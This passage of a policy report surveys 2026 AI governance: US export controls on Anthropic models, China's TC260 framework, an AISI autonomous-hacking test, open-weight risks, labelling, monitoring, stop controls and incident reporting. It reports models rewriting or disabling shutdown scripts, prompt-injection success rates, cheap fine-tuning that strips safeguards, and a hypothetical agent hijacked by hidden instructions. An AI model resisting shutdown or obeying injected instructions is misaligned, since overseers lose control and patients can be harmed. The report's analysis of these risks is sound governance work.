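The government first applied export law to finished models on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells an individual company that it needs a licence for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees.

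Anthropic responded by taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company presumably could not reliably tell American users from foreign ones. Customer-identity checks would have allowed a narrower response, although checking the nationality of every chatbot user would be expensive and intrusive.

The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter's explanation that "appropriate safeguards are in place". On 30 June the department ended the directive altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable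 5* (2026).

Whether export law covers remote use of a model is disputed. When somebody in Paris uses a chatbot that runs in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the directive as stretching laws on the transfer of technology to cover mere use. The government didn't publish the directive when it took effect, which made it hard for outsiders to judge. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) had to rely on Anthropic's description, which mentioned only "national security authorities" as the legal basis. The dispute matters to other developers too, because Commerce can send such a letter to any company without first making a general rule.

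The status of the four measures can be summarised as follows.

| US measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips to China | In force since 2022; relaxed for some chips in January 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule on chips and weights | Defunct |
| Identity checks by cloud firms | Proposed in January 2024; not final by early 2026 |
| Directive on Anthropic's models | In force 12 June 2026; ended 30 June 2026 |

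### Export controls as a risk and as a safeguard

In version 3.0, TC260 lists export controls as a safety risk alongside flawed chips and stolen weights. It accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to hold back others' development and maliciously cut the global supply chain. Version 3.0 adds services to the supplies that China could lose.

Some of this is a complaint about economic competition, but it includes a real safety argument. An operator that suddenly loses a supplier may also lose spare parts and security updates. It may then keep old machines running for too long, or mix chips that its software doesn't fully support. If a hospital depends on those machines, its patients bear part of the risk. *Security and Development of High-Density Computing Power in China* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists supply chain security as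 one of five main challenges for China's computing industry, alongside hardware bottlenecks, an incomplete and dependent software stack, energy supply and cybersecurity.

The American argument for restricting chips is that a powerful model could do harm in an adversary's hands. The same chips can train a model that reads X-rays and one that attacks power grids, and a seller can't control which one a buyer will train. Restricting chips slows the buyer's most dangerous projects along with the harmless ones, and gives others time to prepare. Rhodium Group considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, central to the debate. If this happens, even a short lead could become a large one.

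A common objection is that controls push the target country to build its own supply. Wang and colleagues' first recommendation, that China strengthen its independent control of the industry, supports this view. If China succeeds, Washington will have gained a delay but lost its influence over Chinese developers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the delay lasts and how governments use it.

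The two arguments are compatible because they concern different people's safety. A cut-off can make a Chinese hospital's computers less reliable and also delay a Chinese cyberweapon. The June directive strengthened Beijing's argument by showing that Washington could withdraw a service from all foreigners at once, including allies. But each government objects mainly to the other's controls, and China also uses export controls as a safeguard. Under version 1.0 of the framework, companies should comply with export controls when providing models abroad, and DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports on draft Chinese restrictions that would also cover chip design and large computing clusters.

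### The December 2026 network test

Defenders of facilities and weights also face attackers who use AI. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

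The institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for each model.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
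| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

No human helped the models. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both newer models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public using the ordinary service would not get the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A team that noticed the intrusion in the second hour of the attack could have disconnected the machines, but the test does not show how often a well-staffed company would do so.

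The institute ran the model with safeguards missing, but this matters less if an attacker has stolen the weights, because a thief with enough chips can run the model in much the same condition. Attackers therefore have a reason to steal the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, and can use them in further attacks.

RAND allotted $10,000 and several weeks to the single skilled attacker whom SL2 should stop, and that sum would pay for about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The comparison is rough because a developer's network has defenders and Zero Energy had none. Still, an attacker with a small budget may soon have skills that RAND assumed only a larger team could buy. A developer that chose SL2 or SL3 as its goal in 2024 would need to reconsider which defences still achieve it.

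Most attacks outside the laboratory are less advanced. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses exploited were new. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. This puts particular pressure on managerial duties. A company that installs security updates once a month may have been safe enough when attackers needed weeks to find an unpatched server, but not when a search takes hours. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) concluded that frontier models change the risk calculus for all organisations.

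Weight security and access limits can delay the spread of such abilities, but perhaps not for long. In its research on trends in frontier AI, AISI found that models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and that the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautions that open models may not match the more recent jumps as quickly. If they do, defenders have less than a year between the first closed model that can break into a network like Zero Energy and the first downloadable model that can.

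## Controls on how models are developed

Secure development means building a model so that the company knows what went into it, who has changed it and which version it is releasing. Much of this is ordinary software practice, such as reviewing code, restricting who can change it, checking third-party components and fixing the flaws that users report. AI development adds controls on training runs, fine-tuning, versions of the weights and data, and the documents that describe them.

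Safety training is a separate task that shapes what the model will do. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers that rate well. Developers also attack their own models and train them to resist. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes better training methods but reports that attackers who hide malicious instructions in a model's input still succeed about half the time when given ten attempts.

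A company can train a model well for safety but fail to keep track of its versions, or the reverse. For example, a developer might train its chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents, only for an engineer to release a copy saved the week before that training. The training worked, but the public received a model without it. Another developer may keep excellent records of its model even though the model answers every such question.

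### From design to retirement

Governments outside China largely share one template for secure development. In November 2023 the British and American cyber agencies published guidelines with partners in 16 other countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. China wasn't among them, but the guidelines are available in Chinese as NCSC and CISA's *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024). They divide the work into secure design, development, deployment and operation, and follow NIST's practices for secure software.

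The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI builds on them and adds a stage for the end of a system's life. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223, which is not a harmonised standard for the AI Act. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, which also have five stages. NIST's secure development profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, leaves out most of deployment and operation.

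The table combines these texts with the EU's rules for high-risk systems and the developer guidelines in the Chinese Framework 1.0. In the British code, a "system operator" is a company that builds a model into a system and runs it.

| Stage | Technical measure | Record or approval | Responsible role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose the model and limit its access with likely attacks in mind (UK, Singapore) | Security risk assessment (UK, Singapore); ethics review (China) | Developer and system operator (UK); system owner (Singapore); developer (China) |
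| Training | Separate environment with restricted access (UK); encrypted data (China) | Inventory of data, models and versions (UK, Singapore) | Developer (China); also system operator (UK) |
| Release | Publish hashes of the model's files (UK) | Technical documentation with signed test reports (EU) | Developer (UK); provider (EU) |
| Update | Keep the ability to return to an earlier version (China, NIST) | New security test after a major update (UK); revised documentation (EU) | Developer (China, UK); provider (EU) |
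| Retirement | Securely delete data and settings (UK) | Keep the documentation for ten years (EU) | Developer or system operator, with whoever manages the data (UK); provider (EU) |

At the design stage, China's TC260 advises developers to hold internal discussions, consult experts, conduct ethics reviews and listen to public opinion as they plan a model and select its data. The British and Singaporean texts start from how an attacker might get in. An ethics committee might stop a secure but harmful project, such as software for guessing people's religion from photographs, but it probably wouldn't notice that a harmless project gives a chatbot the password to the payroll system.

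The main reason to train models in a separate environment is that engineers need freedom to experiment. They install unfamiliar packages and give one another broad permissions, which is tolerable on a machine that can't write to the store of finished weights. NIST recommends protecting weights against unauthorised changes as well as theft. Reviewers can't spot a bad change by reading 400 billion numbers the way they can by reading code, so a log of who changed a file, and when, matters even more for weights than for ordinary software.

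Article 11 of the EU AI Act sets the most detailed documentation requirements for release. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must write technical documentation explaining how it built the system, including any third-party pre-trained model it used and what it changed. The documentation also covers the computing resources, data, cybersecurity measures and tests. The responsible people must date and sign the test reports. Small companies may use a simplified form.

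The matching technical duty is in Article 15, which requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life and gives backups and fail-safe plans as examples of robustness measures. Where relevant, providers must also address attacks such as adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. EU lawmakers don't specify how many such inputs a system must withstand.

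A developer can reverse a faulty update only if it has kept everything the earlier version needed. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot starts recommending wrong doses after an update. The developer still has the old weights, but it has since rewritten the chatbot's instructions and replaced the output filter, and the new versions don't work properly with the old model. TC260 addresses part of this problem by telling developers to manage versions of both products and datasets. Reversing an update also restores any flaw that the update had fixed. NIST recommends deciding beforehand when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier one.

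The British code treats a major update as a new version that needs another round of security testing. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments that support this requirement. Researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. A developer that tested only the coding feature after such an update would have missed the malicious advice, which was the more serious problem.

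Few of the texts cover retirement well. In version 1.0, TC260 gives it only half a sentence, which tells developers to handle user data properly when they end a product. Its later guidelines cover four stages, the last of which is use, although according to CNR, version 3.0 expects companies to build in safety at every step up to a product's exit. The British code has the fullest instructions, but deletion can hinder later investigations. If a patient finds out two years later that a retired system misread a scan, investigators can consult the documentation kept under the EU's ten-year rule but may have no model left to examine.

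### Aims without methods

Some entries in these texts describe a result that nobody knows how to produce, and explainability is the clearest example. In version 1.0, TC260 lists it as a technical measure and says developers should constantly improve it until explanations accurately reflect how a system produces its outcomes, but names no technique for doing so. TC260 also calls for research on explainability among its governance measures, which suggests that no method existed yet.

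Two years later, in version 3.0, TC260 still warns that opaque reasoning makes outputs hard to predict and faults hard to correct or trace to anyone responsible. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0, groups explainability with watermarking and kill switches as "specific" technical steps. But developers can't simply add explainability to a model as they can a watermark.

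The EU AI Act has a milder form of the same gap. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. A provider can meet part of this requirement with good instructions, for example by stating how often a score is wrong and for whom. But if the system uses a large neural network, the deployer may not be able to learn why it gave a particular applicant a low score.

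TC260 also tells developers to find "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" that keep ethical risks controllable. Alignment here means making a model act on the values its developer intends, and finding reliable ways to do this is one of the field's main unsolved problems. Such entries help researchers and funders see what is missing, but they work badly as controls. An auditor can check whether a developer published a hash or kept last month's weights, but has no comparable way to check whether an alignment algorithm is reliable, so a company will tend to submit a document on the subject instead.

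### Models that anyone can download

Most of the scheme above assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and train them further. *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, describes Kimi K3 as the world's largest open-weight model at its release in July 2026. The model's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

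Separate training environments and documentation still work after a model is published. Published hashes become more useful, because users can check that a copy from another website is genuine. The developer can no longer rely on returning to an earlier version or retiring the model as controls, because these affect only its own copies.

The developer's filters also stay on its servers when someone downloads the model. In tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

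An open-weight model includes its developer's safety training, but others can undo it. Researchers have tried "unlearning", which removes dangerous knowledge from a finished model and is meant to resist later tampering. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. They found more promise in filtering harmful topics out of the data before training, because the model then has no such knowledge to recover. But filtering seems to work less well against simple abilities, such as writing abusive text, than against complex ones, such as helping to develop weapons. They call protections for open-weight models immature.

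The decision to release an open-weight model is the last control that its developer fully holds. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy governing this decision. ChinaTechNews reports that a model now needs separate approvals for DeepSeek's hosted service and for publication of its weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate model with the strongest model that people can already download and with the leading closed models.

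The reasoning is presumably that a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already on people's computers. That is sound for a single release, but each developer that publishes a slightly stronger model raises the baseline for the next, and a series of small steps could end at a model that nobody would have approved in one go. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent this, and DeepSeek's policy refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

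*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight releases, found large differences in safety practice between companies and countries, and no common standard for when or how to publish an advanced model. It proposes tiers of openness, with more access to models that their developers have shown to be safe.

Chinese officials have taken the risks of open-weight models more seriously with each version of the framework. In 2024 TC260 recommended open-source release as a way to strengthen the supply chain, and the only risk it mentioned was that flaws could pass from one model to another. Version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer describe as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, warned that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call the remedy "unsatisfying" because TC260 proposed only to strengthen the assessment of how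 flaws spread from open-weight models.

The criticism is fair, since assessment alone does not stop someone from deliberately removing the safeguards. But version 2.0 also repeated the advice to keep weapons material out of training data. Although TC260 didn't present this as a remedy for open models, the evidence Bengio and colleagues cite suggests it is one of the better ones available.

In version 3.0, TC260 is more candid about the limits of openness and nearly as critical of closed models. It objects that a single company designs a closed model's safety mechanisms, which outsiders can't easily audit and users can't adjust. The new version also sets out prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, according to the interviewer in a state-television interview republished by the overseas Chinese news site 华侨网 (2026). Such prohibitions give honest companies a clear rule but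 have much less effect on criminals, and the framework isn't binding on either.

The EU exempts the developer of a general-purpose model from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, provided the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open licence. The developer must still have a copyright policy and summarise its training data. According to PPC Land, the licence has to allow people to use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or if it collects users' personal data in exchange for access, unless it collects the data strictly for security.

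The exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. This limit is in the right place, but the developer of such a model must assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents without being able to see what happens on other people's machines. It can do most of this work only before publication, and afterwards it depends on others to report what went wrong.

California's S.B. 53 places the same duties on developers above its compute threshold whether or not they publish a model's weights, except that the security duty covers only unreleased weights. The vetoed S.B. 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down all copies of a model under their control. Its drafters excluded other copies after critics objected that nobody could switch them off.

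### A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model

Suppose a firm in Lyon downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The firm fine-tunes the model on 20,000 patient questions paired with nurses' answers. If each pair is 500 tokens long and the firm makes three passes through the data, the fine-tuning uses 30 million tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) determine whether the firm has become a developer itself, or a "provider" in the EU's terms. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a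 third of the original training compute:

Original training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Threshold: one third of this, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^7) = 1.26 × 10^19 FLOP

The firm is below the threshold by a factor of about 170,000. Since both calculations use the same number of parameters, the firm could have compared only the token counts. It would need to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third.

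If the firm doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the Commission's general thresholds instead. The firm is far below both of the resulting figures, which are about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't.

If the firm crossed the line with an ordinary general-purpose model, it would have to document only its own changes and the data it added. The test does not cover the original developer. As Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out, further training by that developer never creates a new model under the guidelines, however much compute it uses, so the developer's existing duties continue to apply.

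The test measures the effort put into a modification, but a small effort can change a model greatly. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that few current modifications should reach the threshold. Lawyers at Technology's Legal Edge, which published the piece, have seen institutions quickly change what open models could do by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets.

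Removing safeguards takes even less compute. Three passes over 100 examples of 500 tokens would take 6.3 × 10^16 FLOP for this model, a hundred-millionth of the compute used in its original training. The person who did it wouldn't become a provider under the compute test, and the original developer isn't responsible for the modification, so nobody would have a model developer's duties for the change.

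In the Commission's defence, a test based on effects would require every small firm to run expensive evaluations to find out which law applies to it. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a modification as significant if it uses little compute but changes the model drastically. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A firm that stays below a third is therefore probably safe from enforcement by the Commission, though its customers may still be at risk.

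The compute test doesn't affect the rules on use. If the Lyon firm sells its model to hospitals for deciding which emergency patients a doctor sees first, it is the provider of a high-risk system. Once those rules apply, it will need full technical documentation under Article 11 and will have to describe a model that somebody else built. If the original developer used the open-source exemption, the firm may have only public information to work from.

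California's S.B. 53 would not cover the same firm, because it defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. S.B. 1047 had included a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a cost of more than $10 million. The compute figure is close to a third of California's general threshold, so the two legislatures reached much the same fraction.

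Voluntary guidance fills some of the gap for careful firms. The University of Oxford's *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, a checklist for its staff, has them confirm that the publisher is real and has a traceable history, compare the file's checksum (a short code such as a hash) with the published one, and establish who is responsible for the model. A matching checksum shows that nobody altered the file in transit, but it doesn't help if the publisher's own copy was flawed. Under the British code, a company that uses a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice in writing, and should repeat the evaluations itself.

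In China, responsibility depends on who offers the service, regardless of the amount of compute. If a firm in Hangzhou fine-tunes the same model and opens it to the public, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI make it responsible for the output as a producer of online content. The firm must use a foundation model from a lawful source and, if the service can shape public opinion, complete the safety assessment and filing. When it discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities. The measures don't apply if the firm uses the model only internally. It is unclear whether they apply if the firm only uploads its modified weights for others to use, since that may not count as offering a service.

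The Hangzhou firm should also review the developer's statement of responsibility, as TC260 advises service providers in version 1.0. For a downloaded model, this statement may be short. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability. The firm can trace the chain of responsibility back to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek has accepted no responsibility for what happens after the model is downloaded.

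## Controls on services in operation, including AI agents

Developers test one version of a system on the inputs they think of. After release, the users, inputs and connected tools all change, even if the model's weights stay the same. For example, a travel company might test a chatbot on questions about luggage, but customers might later ask which vaccinations they can skip, which nobody tested. If an engineer then connects the chatbot to the booking system, a misunderstanding that used to produce a wrong answer could cancel a customer's flight.

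Controls on services begin with conditions for launch and continue with labels, monitoring, ways to stop the system and incident reports. AI agents need further controls because they act on other systems, often before a person has read their output.

### Entry to the market

China's filing procedure is a general gate for public generative services that can shape opinion. It usually takes four steps before launch:

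1. The company tests its data, filters and answers against the national standard and writes a safety assessment.
2. It sends the assessment to its provincial cyberspace office, along with the user agreement, annotation rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and may try out the service. They then pass the application to the national Cyberspace Administration.
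4. If the national regulator accepts the application, it assigns a filing number, which the company shows to users with the name of the model.

The procedure works much like a licence, although the word "filing" suggests that the company only notifies the regulator. If a model has already completed the filing, an app built on it normally needs only a simpler registration with the provincial office. The company also enters its algorithm in a separate national register and has ten working days to update the entry after a change.

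In the EU, most providers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own compliance. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants will check whether the software meets the AI Act's requirements, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE mark and register the software in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment to the Act, confirms that biometric systems are the only ones listed in Annex III that can need an outside assessor. AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law.

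The United States has no general requirement for approval before an AI service is released, although some sectors have their own, such as the approval of medical devices. According to CSIS, the White House briefly considered government review of models before release, after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026. The order that followed in June only set up a voluntary process for companies to give the government early access.

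The Chinese procedure lets officials stop a bad service before anyone uses it, but they examine the service as it is at launch. Self-declaration is quicker and scales to thousands of products, but a provider's mistake may remain until a customer complains or an inspector asks for the documents.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems intended to produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of a general image generator, it can stay on the market only if its provider has reasonable safeguards.

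The technical measures can include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering prompts and checking outputs. The managerial duty is to deal with misuse that the provider observes or others report, including ways around the filters. A provider could therefore pass every test and later break the rule by ignoring reports of a new way around the filters. The European Union considers how an open-source model was released when judging which corrections are reasonable.

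### Labels on AI-generated content

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 called for explicit and implicit labels that would follow AI-generated content from creation to distribution. Chinese regulators made both kinds compulsory from September 2025. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as words on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. An implicit label is data inside the file that identifies the content as AI-generated, names the service and gives the item a number.

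A visible label on a picture and a label in the file's metadata partly make up for each other's weaknesses. A screenshot usually keeps the visible label but loses the metadata, while cropping can remove the visible label and leave the metadata. Someone determined to deceive people can remove both, or make the picture on their own computer with an open-weight model that adds neither.

China also places duties on the users and platforms that spread the content. Users must declare AI-generated material when they post it. Platforms must check the file data and mark the post as AI-generated if they find an implicit label, as possibly AI-generated if the only evidence is the user's declaration, and as suspected AI-generated if they find other traces. A service may provide a copy without a visible label if the user asks for one, but it must set out the user's responsibilities in an agreement and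 keep a record for at least six months.

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

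Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. For generative systems already on the market by then, the European Union gave providers until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to notify users in advance that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI. They must also label generative output, and make the label clear if people could easily mistake the output for something real. The decree under the Act allows a machine-readable label as long as the company also gives users at least one notice that they can perceive. The Act places this duty on the company that provides the AI, not on a person who merely posts the output.

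If a teacher in Lyon posts an AI-generated cartoon of a dragon, European law requires only that the provider add the hidden mark, because the cartoon isn't a deepfake. If the teacher used a service in Shanghai, the service would normally have to add a visible label too, and the teacher would have to declare that the picture was AI-generated when posting it. The Chinese rule makes it easier to find unlabelled fakes, but if most pictures online have the same label, readers may stop noticing it.

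Labels mainly protect people from being deceived about the source of content. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, a label doesn't make that dose safer.

### Monitoring, logs and human oversight

The EU divides monitoring of high-risk AI systems between deployers and providers. A deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's performance and inform the provider of risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an employer must also notify affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

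Under Article 72, the provider follows a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Dividing monitoring between the provider and the employer makes sense because they see different data. Three strange rankings at one employer may look like chance, but a provider that hears of three at each of forty employers can be fairly sure that the software is faulty.

Much of the evidence comes from the automatic logs that Article 12 requires, which must record the events needed to identify risks and monitor the system. How useful the logs are depends on what the provider chooses to record. A log that contains only final scores would show that an applicant's score fell from 80 to 20 after an update, but not which part of the application caused the change.

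The European Union relaxed its rules on monitoring plans in July 2026. The Commission can no longer impose a standard template. It will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for listed purposes start.

Many existing systems may be exempt from these duties for years. A provider that sold at least one unit of a model before the starting date can keep selling that model unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements. The rules apply only if the design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigns, even those that would make the product safer.

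The European Commission's *Article 14* page (text as of 27 July 2026) details the provider's duty to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without thinking. For remote biometric identification, which includes finding a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities where it is deemed disproportionate.

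TC260 gives more of this work to service providers. In version 1.0, it advises them to monitor risks in real time and maintain a minimum level of function during a fault or an attack. Their contracts should let them cut off customers who misuse the system. They should also explain how accurate the product is and prepare an explanation for AI decisions with significant effects.

TC260 also gives users a role in supervising the AI, which it proposes to support through consent forms and service agreements. This is much weaker than the EU's requirement for a trained person with authority, because few people read service agreements. However, TC260 asks hospitals, government departments and organisations in other key sectors to supervise the AI themselves and keep it under human control.

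China's Cybersecurity Law has long required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum the EU sets for logs from high-risk AI systems. But a network log may record when a user connected without recording what the model did.

### Who can stop a system

Policies on human control often rely on somebody being able to switch the system off. This depends on who has the switch, what it stops and whether it works when the model misbehaves.

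The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to let the deployer's staff interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The safe state matters because if a payment system stops after taking money from one account and before crediting another, the customer is worse off than if it had kept running. The applicants or patients whom a system assesses have no right to stop it themselves.

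Version 2.0 of TC260's framework includes circuit breakers and "one-click control". A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a limit, for example when an agent sends more than a hundred emails in a minute. It can react when nobody is watching, but only to problems that someone anticipated. One-click control, by contrast, requires a person to notice the problem and activate the control.

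California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to have a "kill switch" in place before they began to train a model. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the resources they rented out. CSIS describes the kill switch as one of the bill's most controversial provisions and found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

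Only the European text gives the stop control to people who use the system, and only to those an employer or other deployer has put in charge. The developer's switch is more powerful because it can stop every copy on the developer's servers, but it also cuts off customers who are using the model safely. Anthropic showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model very quickly when it took two models offline in June 2026. A hospital that depended on one of them would have needed another way to do the work.

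A stop instruction may also fail if it relies on the model's cooperation. In version 3.0, TC260 cites industry reports that some models refused to stop and changed or disabled the shutdown script to finish their task. The shutdown switch therefore has to work from outside the model, for instance by ending the process on a machine the model can't control and cancelling its passwords. Managers also have to name the people who may use the switch without asking permission, and have them practise using it.

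### Reporting incidents

Incident reports let an authority warn others about a problem that one company has discovered. The rules differ on which events a company must report and how soon.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Serious incidents | National authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
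| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developer | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer that has signed | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| S.B. 53 (California) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
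| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Critical safety incidents | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | Developer above the compute threshold | Results of its risk management, including incident monitoring | Science ministry | None for a single incident |
| Cybersecurity incident rules (China) | Network operator | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector's regulator and the police | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

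China's short deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025, not from a law on AI. The 2023 measures on generative AI impose a separate duty to report illegal output.

Schwab and colleagues also found that reporting duties across twenty jurisdictions mostly run through channels that governments built for other purposes. A data protection office will receive reports of leaked records, for example, but there may be no channel for reporting a dangerous answer from a chatbot.

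The European deadlines for reporting serious incidents with high-risk systems run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of one. *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a provider send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A deployer must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately. Under *Article 26*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the deployer takes on the reporting duty if it can't reach the provider.

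Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, formally came into force in August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems start only in December 2027 for listed purposes, so the duty presumably has little to apply to until then. A separate reporting duty for models with systemic risk already applies. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, reports that the Commission has published a template for these models and that filing a report doesn't amount to an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance should encourage prompt reporting, since a company's lawyers might otherwise advise it to wait.

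Suppose a company has developed both a frontier model and an agent that ranks emergency text messages for ambulance services. It releases the agent in mid-December 2027. Somebody sends a message with hidden instructions, the agent follows them and moves a real emergency to the bottom of the list, and the patient dies. The company learns of this on 3 January 2028. Its duties depend on where the patient was:

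- In Munich, the company must report by 13 January. The report goes to the AI Office because the same company built the model and the agent. If another firm had built the agent, that firm would report to the German authority.
- In Sacramento, one death doesn't reach California's threshold for a catastrophe. The company would have until 18 January if the hijacking counts as a loss of control over the model that caused a death, and it might have no duty to report otherwise.
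- In New York, the same question would arise, but the deadline would be 6 January.
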